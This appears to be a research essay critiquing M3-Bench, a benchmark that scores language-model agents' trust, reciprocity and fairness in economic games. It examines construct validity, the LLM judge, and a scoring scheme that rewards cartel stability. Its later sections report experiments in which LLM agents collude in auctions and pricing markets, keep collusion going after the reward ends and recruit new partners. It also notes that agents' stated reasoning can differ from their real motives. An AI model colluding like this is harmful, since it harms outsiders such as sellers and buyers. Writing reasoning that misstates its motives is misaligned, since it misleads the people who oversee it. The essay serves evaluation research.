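In the ultimatum game, resisting exploitation can lower an agent's distributive fairness score, even though the definition of distributive fairness includes such resistance. A responder who refuses 2 units out of 10 is resisting exploitation. Of the four indicators, one rewards acceptance, another rewards payoff efficiency, and a third rewards small differences in payoff. These indicators score 1, 1 and 0.4 if the responder accepts, and 0, 0 and 1 if it refuses, because both players then get nothing. The fourth indicator depends only on the offer, so refusing lowers the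 average by (1 + 1 − 0.6)/4, or 35 points out of 100.

Payoff also has a large influence on the other scores. Payoff efficiency is an indicator in 13 of the 24 games, and seven more use a similar measure, such as group welfare or expected winnings. Because agents are also instructed to maximise their own payoff, a high action score partly reflects how well an agent follows that instruction. An agent that gave up points to help a partner might show more relational investment yet get a lower score.

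Xie and colleagues reasonably answer some of these concerns by presenting the profile as an interpretive summary of the evidence from the three views, which does not replace the results for each game. On that reading, the theory supplies a vocabulary for discussing results, and the benchmark does not need a validated scale for each construct. A developer could use such a profile to find games in which a model's words and actions differ, but not to justify saying that one model is more trustworthy than another.

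### What agreement with human raters can establish

Xie and colleagues also checked whether the judge was reliable. Three experts rated a sample of 200 games, and the judge's scores agreed strongly with theirs, although the study gives no figure for this agreement. A different judge model produced the same main findings on a subset of games, and so did reworded prompts. The judge, Claude Opus 4.5, also has the highest average for messages, but they found no significant sign that it favoured models from its own provider or longer explanations.

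Agreement with experts shows that the judge reads a text roughly as people do. Because the experts read the same text, their agreement can't establish that it gives the real reason for a move. Evidence from simulated markets suggests that what an agent writes can differ from the real reason for its moves. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, forced one firm to cut its price and recorded how its rival, a language-model agent, responded. Most agents that wrote about price wars never started one. A judge that scored only their notes might have rated them highly on intent to punish.

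It is also unclear how the judge's ratings are converted into the reasoning score. The judge's prompt specifies eight ratings, most of them about motives, but the scoring appendix lists six indicators, including awareness of risk and consistency between plan and action. Only planning ahead and modelling the opponent clearly appear in both lists. A score of 97 could therefore mean that a model states cooperative motives, or that it explains its strategy in detail.

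### Three tests for a construct

A measure has construct validity if it provides evidence about the property it is named after. Psychologists developed the idea for properties such as personality traits. Three tests are especially useful here:

- Convergence: different indicators of the same construct should agree about which agents have more of it.
- Separation: indicators of different constructs should agree less closely than indicators of the same one.
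- Prediction: a score from some games should predict behaviour in games that played no part in calculating it.

Many AI benchmarks lack evidence of construct validity. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 papers that introduced language model benchmarks and found that 53.4% offered some such evidence. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Where the papers defined what they measured, 47.8% of the definitions were contested.

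Social exchange theory also has problems of its own. Cropanzano and Mitchell complained in a 2005 review, *Social Exchange Theory*, that tests of the theory relied on "an incompletely specified set of ideas". Cropanzano, Anthony and colleagues developed this criticism in a 2017 review of the same title, arguing that many of the theory's constructs overlap, that researchers treat harm as if it were only a lack of help, and that the theory explains behaviour after the fact better than it predicts it.

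B's defection in round 5 of the ten-round record illustrates all three criticisms. It can count as reciprocity or as norm enforcement, and it both withholds a benefit and does harm. The theory can explain it afterwards as repayment, but it could equally have explained cooperation in that round as an investment in the relationship. A separate option to punish, which many experiments include, would distinguish doing harm from withholding a benefit.

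#### Separation

M3-Bench's construct table has the same overlap. It lists the timing of a late betrayal under trust and the delay before late defection under relational investment, so A's defection in round 10 would lower both scores. It also lists forgiveness under reciprocity, but puts the closely related rate of recovery after a defection under relational investment. If researchers calculated scores from this table, trust, reciprocity and relational investment would rise and fall together partly because they were measured from the same moves.

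The published results allow a rough test of whether the action scores measure a general tendency to reciprocate. If they do, models that did well in the repeated prisoner's dilemma should also have done well in the gift-exchange game and the trust game on a network, which also involve returning benefits, and less reliably in Kuhn poker, which doesn't. Across the eleven models, the prisoner's dilemma scores correlate with those from the other games as follows.

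| Other game | Correlation with the repeated prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|
| Trust game on a network | 0.85 |
| Gift exchange | 0.28 |
| Kuhn poker | 0.86 |

The scores correlate strongly with those from the trust game, but just as strongly with skill at poker. With only eleven models, a correlation must exceed about 0.60 to be clearly different from zero, so the 0.28 for gift exchange is very imprecise. But the two high correlations suggest that the scores reflect a general ability to play games well at least as much as any social tendency.

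*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) found a similar problem in tests of knowledge and reasoning. Psychologists often use factor analysis, which looks for a few hidden abilities that could explain why scores on many tests are correlated. Applied to language models, the method produces a dominant factor that appears to mainly reflect model size. Kearns therefore built a statistical model in which size influences abilities and abilities influence test scores, with some measurement error. The resulting estimates predicted scores on unfamiliar benchmarks better than estimates from scaling laws, which predict performance from size.

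Researchers could apply the same idea to exchange constructs by asking whether two indicators of trust still agree among models of equal general ability. This test would need many more than eleven models. They could also measure trust and reciprocity in each of several games. Trust in one game should correlate more strongly with trust in another game than with reciprocity in the same game. If it didn't, the scores would reflect the games more than the constructs.

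Formatting errors, such as a missing bracket, could also make a model appear to lack social ability. M3-Bench gives a reasoning score of 0 when the software cannot read the explanation, and an overall score of 0 for a game with an invalid action. Bean and colleagues recommend testing separately whether a model can follow the required output format.

#### Prediction

Xie and colleagues sensibly propose testing whether games with a high *σ* contain more betrayals, broken promises or deceptive messages. They would measure success by the probability that a randomly chosen game with such an event has a higher *σ* than a randomly chosen game without one. A value of 0.5 would mean that *σ* predicts no better than chance. They report no results for this test.

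The test would also need separate data, because broken promises already lower the score for messages, which is part of *σ*, so predicting them from the same game would be partly circular. A fairer test would calculate *σ* from some games and use it to predict promise-breaking in others, with new partners.

*Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Leibo and colleagues, 2025) places agents in social situations described in ordinary language, where interests partly conflict, and measures how well the agents cooperate without prior practice. An experimenter could test whether M3-Bench profiles predict cooperation in these settings better than a simple measure of general ability does.

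Studies of people give some reason to expect that scores from economic games will transfer poorly to other settings. As *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026) points out, people give less in a dictator game when the rules also let them take money from the other player. If adding one option changes how generous a person seems, a score from one version of a game may not describe a stable trait. Tests of language models can address this by varying the options, payoffs and descriptions, and reporting how much each score changes.

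### High scores in a cartel

Even a valid measure of reciprocity would not show whether reciprocity is desirable. Buyers or sellers who are supposed to compete can use reciprocity to maintain a cartel, in which they restrict competition and share the gains at someone else's expense.

In M3-Bench's auction, four bidders each privately learn what an item is worth to them, from 0 to 100. They can talk before they submit sealed bids, and the highest bidder wins and pays its own bid. Suppose the values are 80, 60, 40 and 20. Standard theory predicts that competing bidders will each bid three-quarters of their value, so the winner pays 60 and gains 20. If the others agree to bid 0, the winner can bid 1 and gain 79, and the seller receives 1 instead of 60.

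A bidding cartel whose members take turns winning fits all six exchange constructs. Each bidder steps aside now so that others will step aside later, which is both reciprocity and relational investment. It relies on the others to do so, and they keep their promises. The members divide the gains fairly, each compares the value of staying with the value of cheating, and together they punish anyone who overbids. The relationship is successful by the standards of social exchange theory, but none of the constructs measures the loss to the seller, who is outside it.

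Xie and colleagues score collusion in this auction as bad but cartel stability as good. The table shows the winner's action score, assuming that a bidder without a cartel gets 0 for stability and that the winner's payoff in a perfect cartel counts as full efficiency.

| Indicator | Better if | Competition | Perfect cartel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bidding below one's value | Higher | 0.25 | 0.99 |
| Collusion index | Lower | 1 − 0 = 1 | 1 − 1 = 0 |
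| Cartel stability | Higher | 0 | 1 |
| Payoff efficiency | Higher | 0.25 | 1 |
| Average | | 0.38 | 0.75 |

On these assumptions, colluding doubles the score. If the software left out cartel stability when there was no cartel, the competitive bidder would get 0.50, still well below 0.75. Xie and colleagues say that higher scores are not always better, but they label the scale "higher is better" in their scoring appendix. The auction also counts towards the overall ranking like any other game.

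Experiments suggest that qualities that score well in a profile can help agents collude. In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025), which tested GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, sellers colluded more when they could message each other. In that market, a high score for clear and credible communication would be a warning sign. Oversight by a regulator could reduce collusion, but sellers under time pressure sometimes still coordinated prices.

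Collusion can also last, as other exchange relationships do. In *Sticky Collusion* (2026), agents that had begun to collude for a reward continued after the reward stopped, even when the experimenters told them it had stopped. Replacing one partner did not end the collusion either. While the reward was still available, the remaining agent drew newcomers into it, including agents that ran on different models. Wiping the agents' memory ended the collusion, but a partial memory was often enough to keep it going. A full wipe would also prevent agents from repaying legitimate favours.

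High prices alone do not prove that agents are engaging in this kind of exchange. Tran and Yu define collusion by whether members punish anyone who cheats. To test for it, they made two copies of a running market with the same agents and random settings. In one copy, they forced a firm to cut its price by 10% for one period, then compared the rival's next price in the two copies. A rival interested only in its current profit would match between 29% and 44% of the cut, depending on the prices and the size of the cut. Only a larger response counts as punishment.

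Researchers trained copies of a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, against different scripted rivals. Copies trained against tit-for-tat learned to keep prices high but did not respond to the forced price cut. In four of nine training runs against a rival that cheated, the copies learned to match the cut in full and make it unprofitable. Both kinds of agent could earn almost the full monopoly profit when paired with themselves, but only those trained against a cheater enforced the high price, and even they failed to deter cuts of up to 5%. Of the nine language models tested in pricing with only a prompt, one punished cuts. Others kept prices high for different reasons, such as following a fixed rule that did not depend on the market.

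Forced defections would also show which cooperative agents respond to their partner. A profile needs another number to show the effect on outsiders. In the example auction, the bidders as a group gain 59 from the cartel and the seller loses 59. Reporting both amounts beside the exchange scores would let a reader tell a cartel from a group whose cooperation harms nobody else.
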